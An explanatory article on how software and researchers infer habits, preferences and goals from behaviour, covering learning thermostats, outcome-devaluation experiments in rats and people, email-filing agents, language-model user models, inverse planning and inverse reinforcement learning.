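# Inferring what users want from what they do, and whether learning systems have goals

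## What separates a habit, a preference, an intent and a goal?

Many devices and programs record what their users do and adapt to it. A phone keyboard learns to suggest its owner's usual phrases, and a video site recommends more of what a viewer has watched to the end. Software works out these particular responses from the record, without anyone programming them in. How this works, and how far it can go, is partly a question for machine learning and partly one for older subjects. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, psychologists have asked when an animal acts for a purpose and when from routine, and philosophers have argued about what it takes to have a purpose. The philosophers' argument now has a practical side, because we can also ask whether the learning system itself has a purpose.

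Suppose someone in a household turns the heating down from 20 °C to 17 °C every night at 22:00, and after a while the thermostat starts doing this for them. Google sells some thermostats that learn this way, using a feature named Auto-Schedule. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the feature at first adds every adjustment to its schedule and later adds only adjustments that recur on more than one day.

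Turning the dial at 22:00 is a *habit*, something a person does regularly in a given situation and may keep doing after they stop wanting its result. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, whether or not their behaviour follows it. This household may prefer a cool bedroom to a warm one, or a low gas bill to a high one, and either preference would produce the same turns of the dial. *User intent* is narrower: it is what a person wants a particular request or action to bring about. If the father turns the heating down at 20:30 one Tuesday because the oven has been on all afternoon and the kitchen is stuffy, he wants a cooler kitchen for an hour or so, and his intent doesn't extend to other Tuesdays.

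A *goal*, in the weakest sense, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Even a thermostat that doesn't learn has a goal in this sense, since it turns the boiler on when the room drops below 17 °C and off again above that. People disagree about what more a goal requires. The learning thermostat's goal might be a room at 17 °C, a schedule that matches the dial, or the family's comfort. On ordinary nights all of these would produce the same behaviour, so someone who watches the thermostat only then cannot tell which goal it has, if any.

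People often use these words interchangeably. Google's *An introduction to learning* says the thermostat "learns what temperatures you like" and calls a new setting on the ring "your new preference". The software receives only the adjustment. Reading it as a sign of what the user likes is an assumption that is usually sound but fails in cases like the stuffy kitchen.

### Copying an action and serving the reason for it

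Two more terms come from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. "At 22:00, set 17 °C" is a simple policy. A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number, and designers use it to represent what somebody wants. The system still has to work out which action leads to the highest number.

Suppose the household's baby has a fever one night, and one parent will sit up in the nursery until morning and wants the house kept at 20 °C. A thermostat that has copied the habit still turns the heating down at 22:00.

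A thermostat that serves the reason behind the habit needs something like the following reward function (the numbers are invented). A night at 17 °C earns 2 points for the money it saves, and loses 10 if anybody has to sit up in the cold. On an ordinary night everyone is in bed, so 17 °C scores 2, 20 °C scores 0, and the heating goes down. On the night of the fever, 17 °C scores −8 and 20 °C scores 0, so the heating stays up. The same reward function leads to different actions on the two nights, whereas the copied policy turns the heating down on both, which helps the family only on the ordinary night.

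This comparison favors the second thermostat by assuming that it can detect when a parent is up and that it has the right reward function. If the software had settled on a reward function that included only the gas bill, it would have turned the heating down just as the copying thermostat did. Serving the reason behind an action is therefore better than copying the action only when the system has identified the right reason, and inferring reasons from actions is itself hard.

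The parent finds the house cold and turns the ring back up to 20 °C at 22:05. Any human visitor would understand that the parent intends to keep the house warm tonight. Under the rules Google describes, however, a thermostat in its first days of learning would add this adjustment to its schedule. One with a settled schedule could do the same if the baby's fever lasted and the parent turned the ring up a few nights in a row. The house would then stay warm at night after the baby recovered, until someone corrected the schedule.

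### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists met the same problem in rats. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may be trying to get the food or acting out of habit, and the two look alike from outside. The standard way to tell them apart is the *outcome-devaluation test*, in which researchers make the food unpleasant and see whether the rat still presses the lever.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. A common method is to follow the food with an injection that makes the animal sick. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the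 controls did.

Two details of the design matter most. Every rat had acquired an aversion to something, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general upset cannot explain the difference. The dispenser also stayed empty, so no rat could learn during the test that the lever now produced something nasty. A rat that pressed less had to be combining two things it had learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad. Dickinson's later definition of a goal-directed process, which Butterfill (2022) quotes in *Lecture 02*, has the same two parts: a representation of the causal link between action and outcome, and a representation of the outcome's current value.

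After moderate training, rats respond to the devaluation, but after extended training they keep pressing the lever. Adams reported this in 1982, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications. The rats that keep pressing still dislike the food. In the rat experiments of *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), animals with an aversion to the pellets ate fewer of them but pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less than the controls only when the lever began to deliver pellets again.

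The amount of practice needed to form a habit varies widely. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, estimates that it takes about 360 pairings of press and pellet when the lever is available throughout a long session. When pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, his group's rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward was. Rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one in only half of the tones did not, even though the experimenters had matched the number of rewards. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to an action once its result is certain. Dickinson had proposed in 1985 that a practised animal no longer experiences the link between variations in its pressing and variations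 in its rewards. On both accounts, repetition alone is not enough to form a habit. On Bouton's account, turning a dial that has lowered the heating every time would be likely to become a habit.

The division is also not all-or-nothing. Dickinson found that after a reward was devalued, rats often pressed the lever less but did not stop. Butterfill takes this to mean that habitual and goal-directed processes controlled the same action at the same time, so the term "habitual" strictly applies to the process behind an action rather than to the action itself.

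### The trouble with people

The effect of extended practice is surprisingly hard to show in people. Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown it. In that experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), 31 participants pressed keys for snacks over one day or three. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five more attempts, the last two of which followed Tricomi's procedure closely.

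| What participants did | People | Shorter and longer training | Did longer training weaken the response to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (p = .19) |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No reliable effect (p = .062) |
| Pressed keys for coins, some of which then lost their value | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No (p = .21) |
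| Pressed keys for sweets or corn chips, then ate their fill of one | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No (F < 1) |
| The same, with sweets or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No (F < 1) |

The devaluation worked. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and participants cut their responses for that wrist by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. Extra practice made no reliable difference to how much they cut back. The Bayes factors for the last three experiments were near 4, meaning the data were about four times as probable if training length did not matter as if it did. That is moderate evidence, and de Wit and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been too short. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, with a range from 18 to 254.

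Other groups also failed to replicate Tricomi's result, including one that used a brain scanner, as the original did. Two of these groups noticed that most of their participants, after both short and long training, kept pressing for food they had supposedly just eaten their fill of. They concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so further practice adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler and probably better explanation, which is that many of these people still wanted the food, either because they could save it for later or because they had not eaten enough to be sick of it.

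To check this, the Málaga group replaced snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Training length again had no effect among the 107 students, but this time about two thirds clearly adjusted their pressing. Those who still liked the reward that was meant to lose its appeal changed their behaviour least, and the group found the same pattern when it reanalysed the two earlier data sets. The correlations are small (0.32 in the new data, 0.20 and 0.28 in the old), so still wanting the reward is unlikely to explain every case of continued pressing. But it may explain some, so continued pressing alone is not good evidence of a habit.

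Despite these results, people most likely do form habits, but override them when they have a quiet room and a few seconds to think. In a field study that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which overtrained people made more habitual errors when they had to respond fast, but not when they had time to think. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) does report an effect of training length, using a game on people's own phones. However, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports no success with the field's other standard test, in which the reward keeps its value but responding prevents it.

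The test can mislead in the same way when applied to the household. Suppose the landlord starts paying for the heating and the family still turns it down at 22:00. They may be acting out of habit, or they may have always wanted a cool bedroom and never cared about the bill. Devaluation separates habit from purpose only if the experimenter has correctly guessed which outcome mattered and has actually devalued it.

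A thermostat that learns from a household has less evidence than the experimenter had. It records what people do, but it normally can't change how much they value the result, as the experimenter could by tampering with the food. How much can such a system learn about people's goals from their actions alone? The family can run the experimenter's test on the thermostat. If it turns the heating down to 17 °C every night, they can make that temperature pointless and see whether it still does so. How much could they learn from this about the thermostat's goals, if it has any?

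## How does a system learn a user's habits by watching?

Software can copy a user's habits with only a record of what the user did and a way to recognise similar situations. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two programs that worked this way, one for sorting email and one for scheduling meetings. An *interface agent*, in their usage, is a program that helps a person operate another program. The design is simple enough to follow by hand, and parts of it reappear in systems from 2026.

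### Filing one email

The email agent records each message as a list of *features* that its programmers choose, such as the sender, the people copied in, keywords from the subject line, and whether the user has replied. It also stores what the user did with the message.

Suppose the mother in the thermostat household has one folder for school and another for travel, and the older child's teacher writes to her about a class trip. To predict where she will file the message, the agent calculates the distance between it and every message in memory. For each feature, such as the sender, the agent multiplies the difference between the two messages by the feature's weight, then adds up the results. It derives both the differences and the weights from her past filing. The sender gets a large weight if messages from this sender have nearly always gone to the same place. Two senders count as similar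 if she has treated their mail alike, so the class teacher and the head teacher can be close even if their addresses have nothing in common.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the sender, 0.3 for the subject and 0.1 for the people copied in (all numbers are invented). An earlier message from the head teacher about another trip differs from the new one by 0.3 in sender, 0 in subject and 0.2 in people copied in, so its distance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.20. The agent then keeps only the nearest N messages, here five.

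| Remembered message | Distance | Folder |
|---|---|---|
| Class teacher, homework | 0.15 | School |
| Head teacher, a trip | 0.20 | School |
| Class teacher, a concert | 0.25 | School |
| Travel agent, a trip | 0.50 | Travel |
| Hotel, a booking | 0.60 | Travel |

Each neighbour votes for its own folder, and closer neighbours count for more. If S is the set of neighbours in a given folder and d is a neighbour's distance, the folder's score is

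$$\text{score} = \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{d_s}$$

School scores 1/0.15 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.25, or about 15.7, and Travel scores about 3.7, so the agent predicts School. It also computes how confident to be:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{predicted}}/n_{\text{predicted}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{N}$$

Both formulas are reconstructions from the paper's definitions of their terms. d_predicted is the distance to the closest message in the predicted folder, and d_other is the distance to the closest message in any other folder. The n's count the neighbours within some maximum distance: n_predicted for those in the predicted folder, n_other for those in other folders, and n_total for all of them. n_other is always at least 1, and the agent treats a negative result as zero. If all five neighbours are within range, the confidence is 1 −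 (0.15/3)/(0.50/2) = 0.8. If she had once filed a very similar message under Travel, so that the nearest Travel message lay at 0.15 instead of 0.50, School would still win the vote, but the confidence would drop to 0.33.

The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. The agent suggests an action if its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, and acts without asking if it is above the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would suggest the School folder and wait. The mother might lower the do-it threshold to 0.75 for filing, which she can easily undo, and keep it near 1 for deleting.

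The last factor in the formula keeps a new agent from acting on too few examples. If every remembered message has gone to the same folder, the expression in brackets equals 1, but with only one message in memory the agent multiplies it by 1/5. The resulting confidence of 0.2 is too low even for a suggestion. Google's thermostat does roughly the opposite in its first days, adding every adjustment to the schedule.

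The agent learns from its mistakes by storing what the user did instead. The user can also train it deliberately, for example by creating a message that is blank except for the sender and dragging it into a folder. When its memory is full, the agent deletes the oldest example, so habits the user has dropped eventually disappear from memory. Because the agent keeps the examples themselves instead of reducing them to rules, it can explain a suggestion by showing the earlier messages it was based on.

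The system cannot use information that the programmers left out of the features. A thermostat built this way could not distinguish the evening when the father's kitchen was stuffy from any other Tuesday evening, unless the programmers had included the oven as a feature.

Maes and Kozierok give two conditions for the approach to be worthwhile. The user's behaviour has to be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn. It also has to differ between users, because if everyone did the same thing, a programmer might do better to code that pattern once for everybody. Turning the heating down at 22:00 meets both conditions, since this family does it every night and their neighbours may do it at midnight or never.

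Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. However, the simulated users were only as regular as the researchers made them. The test therefore shows that the method finds a pattern when there is one, but not how regular real people's habits are. The researchers expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning, and had only just started trying the calendar agent in their own office.

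### When the thermostat learned from a visitor

Learning users' habits proved harder in homes. In the 1990s Michael Mozer installed adaptive systems in his own house and lived with them for several months. According to *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), one important conclusion of the project was that such a house has to help its occupants understand how it works, so that they know what to do when it fails.

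Yang and Newman studied the first Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011 and is the forerunner of the ones Google sells now. In 2012 they interviewed 23 people in 19 households, ten of which also kept a diary for about three weeks. Most of these people were well off and worked with technology, so they were more likely than the average person to get on with the device.

One man's pregnant daughter came to stay, and because she disliked hot weather, the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned this as a daily routine. The man had been content with the device in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. The thermostat had correctly inferred that the family wanted a cooler house that week, but it treated this as a lasting preference because it had no record of the daughter or of when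 she would leave.

Nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight found that the learning did not work well. People who often adjusted the heat to changing circumstances had more trouble, which is roughly what you would expect from Maes and Kozierok's first condition.

Several participants ended up managing how the thermostat learned. One decided that the device memorised whatever he did, so he erased the schedule, started again, and limited himself to three adjustments a day. When he later deleted the one-off changes it had stored, it stopped learning from him, and he never found out why. Another was working at home when the room grew hotter and hotter, because the motion sensor had missed him and the device treated the house as empty. He switched the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat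 once an hour for the next six hours to make sure. A thermostat that treats every adjustment as a sign of what people like will misinterpret the adjustments they make to teach it.

It was also unclear whose habits the device should learn. One father refused to let it learn at all because he thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it before going out.

Many participants had bought the thermostat to save energy, and many could not tell whether it did. A device that copies people's adjustments will not necessarily save energy, since people mostly reach for the dial when they are uncomfortable. Later evidence is better, though mixed. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a pilot that two power utilities ran in Washington State from 2013 to 2015. It reports significant savings in the average home but wide variation between homes, with some people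 raising their settings and others lowering them. Nest claimed that a revised version of its schedule learning would save 19.5% on heating and 23.1% on cooling, but these figures come from the company's own simulation.

More sensors could let the thermostat detect guests and ovens, but Yang and Newman doubt that this will ever be enough, because some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting people flag an adjustment as an exception, so that the software ignores it when learning. This would have helped the man with the visiting daughter if he had thought to flag his adjustment when he made it, but people do not always know at the time that what they are doing is exceptional.

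### Putting the guess into words

A record of only a temperature and a time of day can't include the user's reason, such as "because our daughter is staying until Sunday". Recent systems can include such reasons because they describe the user in sentences, which they write with a *language model*, software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text.

An early example learned from corrections. People who use a language model to draft emails often edit the draft before sending it, and their edits show something about what they wanted. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model compare each draft with the edited version and write a preference that would explain the difference, such as "bullet points" or "second-person narrative". The system stored this preference with a numerical summary of the document.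 For a new document, it retrieved the preferences stored with the one or five most similar earlier documents, merged them if there were several, and added the result to the model's instructions. This follows the 1993 design, except that the similar earlier cases supply a description of what the user likes instead of an action.

Across 200 documents, the method cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. The user was again simulated, this time by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had given a different hidden preference for each type of document. Two variants that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than the system that learned nothing. Learning a preference can therefore be worse than not learning it if the system applies it in the wrong situation.

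The version that performed best on emails also shows that a system can help without understanding much. It cut editing by 73%, but its descriptions were closer to the right hidden preference than to the others in only 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Presumably many of the wrong descriptions overlapped with the right ones, since almost any of the simulated user's emails would have improved by being shorter or clearer.

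A *general user model* extends the idea to everything a person does on a computer. The system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) takes screenshots as the person types and clicks. A model that can process images describes in writing what is on the screen and what the person did, and a second model then processes this text in stages.

The *propose* module writes statements about the user, each with its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 10. In one example, the paper's first author keeps switching between his draft and a video about ice cream, and the module writes that he "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. Each statement also gets a decay score, because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date faster than "is a Ph.D. student".

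The *retrieve* module looks for older statements that bear on the new one. It starts from how well the words match and then discounts by age, multiplying the relevance of each statement by

$$\gamma = \exp(-\alpha \cdot 2 \cdot \text{age in days})$$

where α is the decay score. With α on a scale from 0 to 1, a statement with α = 0.1 keeps 82% of its relevance after a day, and one with α = 0.4 keeps 45%. (Elsewhere the paper runs the scale the other way and gives lasting facts a 1.0.) The module also passes over near-duplicates, and a language model then sorts what is left into statements that are identical to the new one, similar to it, or unrelated.

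The *revise* module rewrites old statements using new ones. When the ice cream enthusiast sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the module merges the two observations into "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and the confidence rises to 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence, and a statement whose confidence reaches zero is kept but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

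A thermostat connected to such a model could in principle have handled the daughter's visit correctly. The model would have used her messages about the visit to generate a statement that a guest was staying, with a high decay score. The thermostat could then have attributed the family's adjustments to the visit instead of a new routine. Whether this works depends on how often the model's statements are right.

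### How accurate are the statements?

Shaikh and colleagues first tried the system on email. Eighteen participants each gave it their last 200 messages and judged 30 of the resulting statements, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. On average, they found 76.15% of the full system's statements accurate, and all of those with the highest confidence. In a second study, five people let it watch their screens for five days, and 79% of the statements they checked were accurate.

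A system can score well on accuracy by stating the obvious, such as that the user is using a computer. Two cut-down versions reached 74.41% and 73.28%, not significantly worse than the full system, although one of them wrote statements from single emails without retrieving or revising anything. Retrieving and revising therefore did little for accuracy, but participants preferred the full system's statements in side-by-side comparisons.

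The clearer gain was in the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. On email, the full system scored 0.17, and the version that revised without retrieving scored 0.36. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so scoring statements individually helped only a little. In the five-day study, the system scored 0.28, worse than answering 0.5 every time. Shaikh and colleagues still call it calibrated there because nearly all the error came from too little confidence in true statements. Too little confidence is safer than too much for an assistant that acts on its guesses, but a threshold for acting would be hard to set from these scores.

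The five participants also used an assistant, Gumbo, which drew on the statements to offer help without being asked. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, it planned a cross-country move that took account of her roommate, their budget and the moving date, though half of the conversation with the roommate had not been in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising, but the assistant failed to carry them out. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said he would never have installed the assistant otherwise.

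That reluctance is reasonable, because the screenshots capture whatever is on the screen. An *audit* module therefore checks each observation before the propose module receives it. It follows Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. The module fetches earlier statements about the user and has the language model answer five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go through. For example, if a professor who has never shared a password types one into a bank's website, the answer to the last question is no.

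In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One person was surprised to find friends mentioned by name. Three of the seven came from a participant whose model had treated a phishing email as evidence of her interests. A stranger can therefore plant statements in someone's model by sending them a message. During the five days of screen-watching, the audit let through sensitive topics because the participant had already discussed them with other people. The audit infers what people want to keep private from what they have shared, but a person who tells a friend about an illness has not agreed to have a computer keep notes on it. The participant wanted a stricter standard than her own behaviour implied, and a way to inspect the audit's decisions.

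Shaikh and colleagues recommend running everything on the user's own machine or private servers. This keeps the data away from companies but doesn't protect friends named in the file.

### From what people do to why

Most of these statements describe behaviour, and an assistant that learns only a user's behaviour will tend to help with more of it. If a student keeps asking a chatbot to do her homework, the assistant will get better at doing homework. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the user's motive as well.

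The method uses a language model to record observations, group those from a single day that conflict or recur, and write an "insight" about what might lie behind each group. The model then groups and interprets the insights from all the days in the same way. One observation can belong to several groups, and its meaning depends on the other observations in the group. Someone who spends the afternoon on administrative chores looks overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra duties, but looks like a procrastinator if her urgent work is unfinished.

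Nine people rated insights about themselves and statements from a general user model on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about them (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth does not reduce accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = .08). With nine participants, that is weak support, and one would expect a system that makes riskier inferences to be slightly less accurate. People also tend to accept vague remarks about their character, so showing participants insights about somebody else would be a useful check.

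A separate group of twelve participants rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. When insights guided the assistant, its proposals addressed participants' underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and were just as useful for the task at hand. The system mistakenly described one man's evenings cooking with friends as a problem because they took time away from his research. He agreed that they took time but didn't think anything was wrong. Another participant had been on spring break during the recording, and found that the insights described that week better than they described her in general.

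Ratings like these depend on people's opinions of themselves, whereas the 480 tasks in *AdaptArena* have right answers. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) invented ten users with twelve preferences each and had a language model play them on a shopping site, a forum and a map. They then gave software agents new requests that didn't mention the relevant preference. An agent might have to report the travel time between two universities for a user whose earlier searches were all for driving routes. The agent picks out the two most relevant recordings of the user's past behaviour, a small language model writes down the preference they show, and the agent uses it to carry out the request.

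The best of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, got these results:

| What the agent had to go on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 7.71% |
| Recordings of a different user with conflicting preferences | 7.50% |
| Two recordings of the right user | 15.62% |
| A written list of all the user's preferences | 68.33% |
| The one preference that mattered | 82.92% |

The second row rules out the possibility that just any recording would have helped. The recordings also contained enough information, since two people who watched a sample of them named the correct preference 86% of the time. The agents usually had the right recording too, as the search found it in 72% of cases, but their behaviour fitted the user's preference in fewer than 30%. Shin and colleagues attribute part of the remaining loss to difficulty using web pages, because even when Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fitted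 the preference, it finished only 47% of the tasks. Yet the same model finished 83% when it had the preference in plain words, so difficulty using web pages can't be the main problem. More likely, the written preference was often too vague or incomplete to act on. Newer models may well do better, but real users may make the task harder because they are less consistent than invented ones.

Even a correct sentence such as "prefers to drive" leaves out how much the user would give up in order to drive, so it is no help when driving takes twice as long as the train. A system needs numbers to represent that, and it has to infer them from the same record of behaviour.

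## How does a system get from actions to the preferences behind them?

A planner starts from what a person wants and works out what they should do. *Inverse planning* runs this backwards: it starts from what the person did and asks which wants would have made that a sensible thing to do. The system needs a list of candidate wants with a prior probability for each, and a rule for how probable an action is under each want. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities:

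$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{want}) \times P(\text{want})$$

A rule under which people always choose the best action would be too strict. If the father forgot the dial one night, the system would have to conclude that nobody in the house wanted a cool bedroom. Researchers therefore often use the *noisy-rational model*, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

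$$P(\text{action}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{value of the action})}{\sum_{\text{all options}} \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the option})}$$

The number β measures how closely a person's choices follow the values of the options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming only that the person does nearly as well as possible on average.

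With two options, only the difference in value matters. At β = 1, people choose an option that is better by 1 point 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 points 88% of the time. A system can therefore infer how strongly someone prefers driving from how often they drive. But someone with β = 2 choosing between options 1 point apart behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 choosing between options 2 points apart, so the system has to assume a value for β before it can work out the strength of the preference.

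### A night of free heating

Suppose a family turns the heating down at 22:00, either because they like to sleep cool or because they want a lower bill. Their thermostat starts by treating these two hypotheses as equally likely, and β = 1. On ordinary nights, turning the heating down has the same advantage under both hypotheses, 2 over leaving it at 20 °C.

Then the landlord offers to pay for one night's heating. If the family likes to sleep cool, the advantage of turning the heating down is still 2. If they only wanted a lower bill, turning it down now saves them nothing and makes the house slightly less comfortable, so the advantage is −1.

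| | Likes to sleep cool | Wants a lower bill |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of turning down, ordinary night | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of turning down, ordinary night | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Advantage of turning down, free night | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of turning down, free night | 0.88 | 0.27 |

On an ordinary night the thermostat multiplies both hypotheses by 0.88, which leaves them at 0.5 each. After 300 such nights they are still at 0.5. If the family turns the heating down on the free night, the probability that they like to sleep cool becomes

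$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} \approx 0.77$$

A second free night with the same result would raise the probability to 0.91. If they had left the heating on, it would have dropped to 0.14. So a system meant to infer why people do something should look for situations in which the possible reasons would lead people to act differently. Repeating the usual situation won't separate those reasons, though it can show how strong the preference is.

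How much the thermostat learns from the free night also depends on β. With β = 3, the same observation would raise the probability to 0.95, but with β = 0.1 only to 0.54, because someone who chooses almost at random reveals very little.

Inverse planning can only choose among the hypotheses it is given, and this calculation leaves out habit. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the family turns the dial out of habit and would do so with probability 0.88 on any night, and start all three at one third. After the free night, "likes to sleep cool" and "habit" each have probability 0.43, and "wants a lower bill" has 0.13. The free night is still evidence against the bill, but the probability that the family likes to sleep cool is now too low for a confident answer.

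### What people infer from a detour

People seem to reason in a similar way about each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people 99 short animations of an "alien", a small circle, moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some mazes, a solid wall blocked the way, and the shortest route to both goal A and goal B went around it. While the alien was going around, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal. In other mazes, the wall had a gap. When the alien went around that wall, people rated B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The alien took the same steps in both kinds of maze, but people could infer more from them when it had passed up a shortcut. Free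 heating likewise makes it easier to infer a person's preferences from the thermostat, because it removes one of the reasons to turn the dial.

The researchers compared the ratings with several inverse-planning models and with a simple heuristic, that the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the alien to change its mind on the way, correlated 0.97 with people's average ratings. The heuristic correlated 0.96, so most of the animations could not show whether people were using inverse planning or something simpler. Better evidence comes from a few cases in which the latest step fitted A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier gone around the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them almost the same. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal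 had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the inverse-planning model and 0.91 for the heuristic.

A model that allowed only one fixed goal did worse in the first experiment (0.82). It could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it fitted best with β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model that allowed changes of mind. A system with the wrong list of wants therefore makes people appear less rational. The thermostat that learned from the visiting daughter had a related problem because it could not represent a want that would last a week.

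Baker and colleagues told the participants that the aliens were pursuing goals and marked those goals on the screen, which made the task easier than interpreting a thermostat's behavior.

### From two hypotheses to a whole space of them

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies this kind of reasoning to reward functions. It starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. The system may have to consider every possible assignment of numbers to outcomes, rather than just two hypotheses.

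Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set is large and always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, since any behaviour is optimal for a person who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This avoids the zero function, but it is a convention that adds no evidence about preferences, and a family that barely cared about the temperature would appear to care a lot.

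Observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about their preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for a noisy version of the problem, but their result holds only if the noise follows the formula they assume.

Assuming optimal behaviour also caused practical trouble, because people make mistakes and there may be no sensible reward function that fits everything they do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with this using records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The paper described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to find the weights.

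Their method requires the model's routes to contain, on average, as many left turns, motorway miles and so on as the drivers' routes did. Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement. The method picks the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most evenly spread and so adds no preference that the totals don't call for. The result is

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f)}{Z}$$

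where f lists the route's features, θ lists their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy-rational formula again, applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. To find the weights, the algorithm compares the model's totals with the drivers' and adjusts. If the drivers made fewer left turns than the model expects, it makes left turns more costly and tries again, until the totals match.

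The maximum-entropy model applies the noise to whole routes, so equally good routes get equal probability. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the noise at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, as if drivers preferred the separate one.

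Ziebart and colleagues tested the fitted model on 7,403 held-out trips. Its most likely route matched 78.79% of the distance driven, compared with 72.38% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The gain over the nearest competing form of IRL was only about one percentage point, so most of the improvement came from learning drivers' preferences, not from the particular form of IRL. Because the model learned preferences about roads and turns instead of particular routes, it could also predict trips that no driver in the data had made. The researchers suggested using such predictions to turn on a home's heating before the driver arrives.

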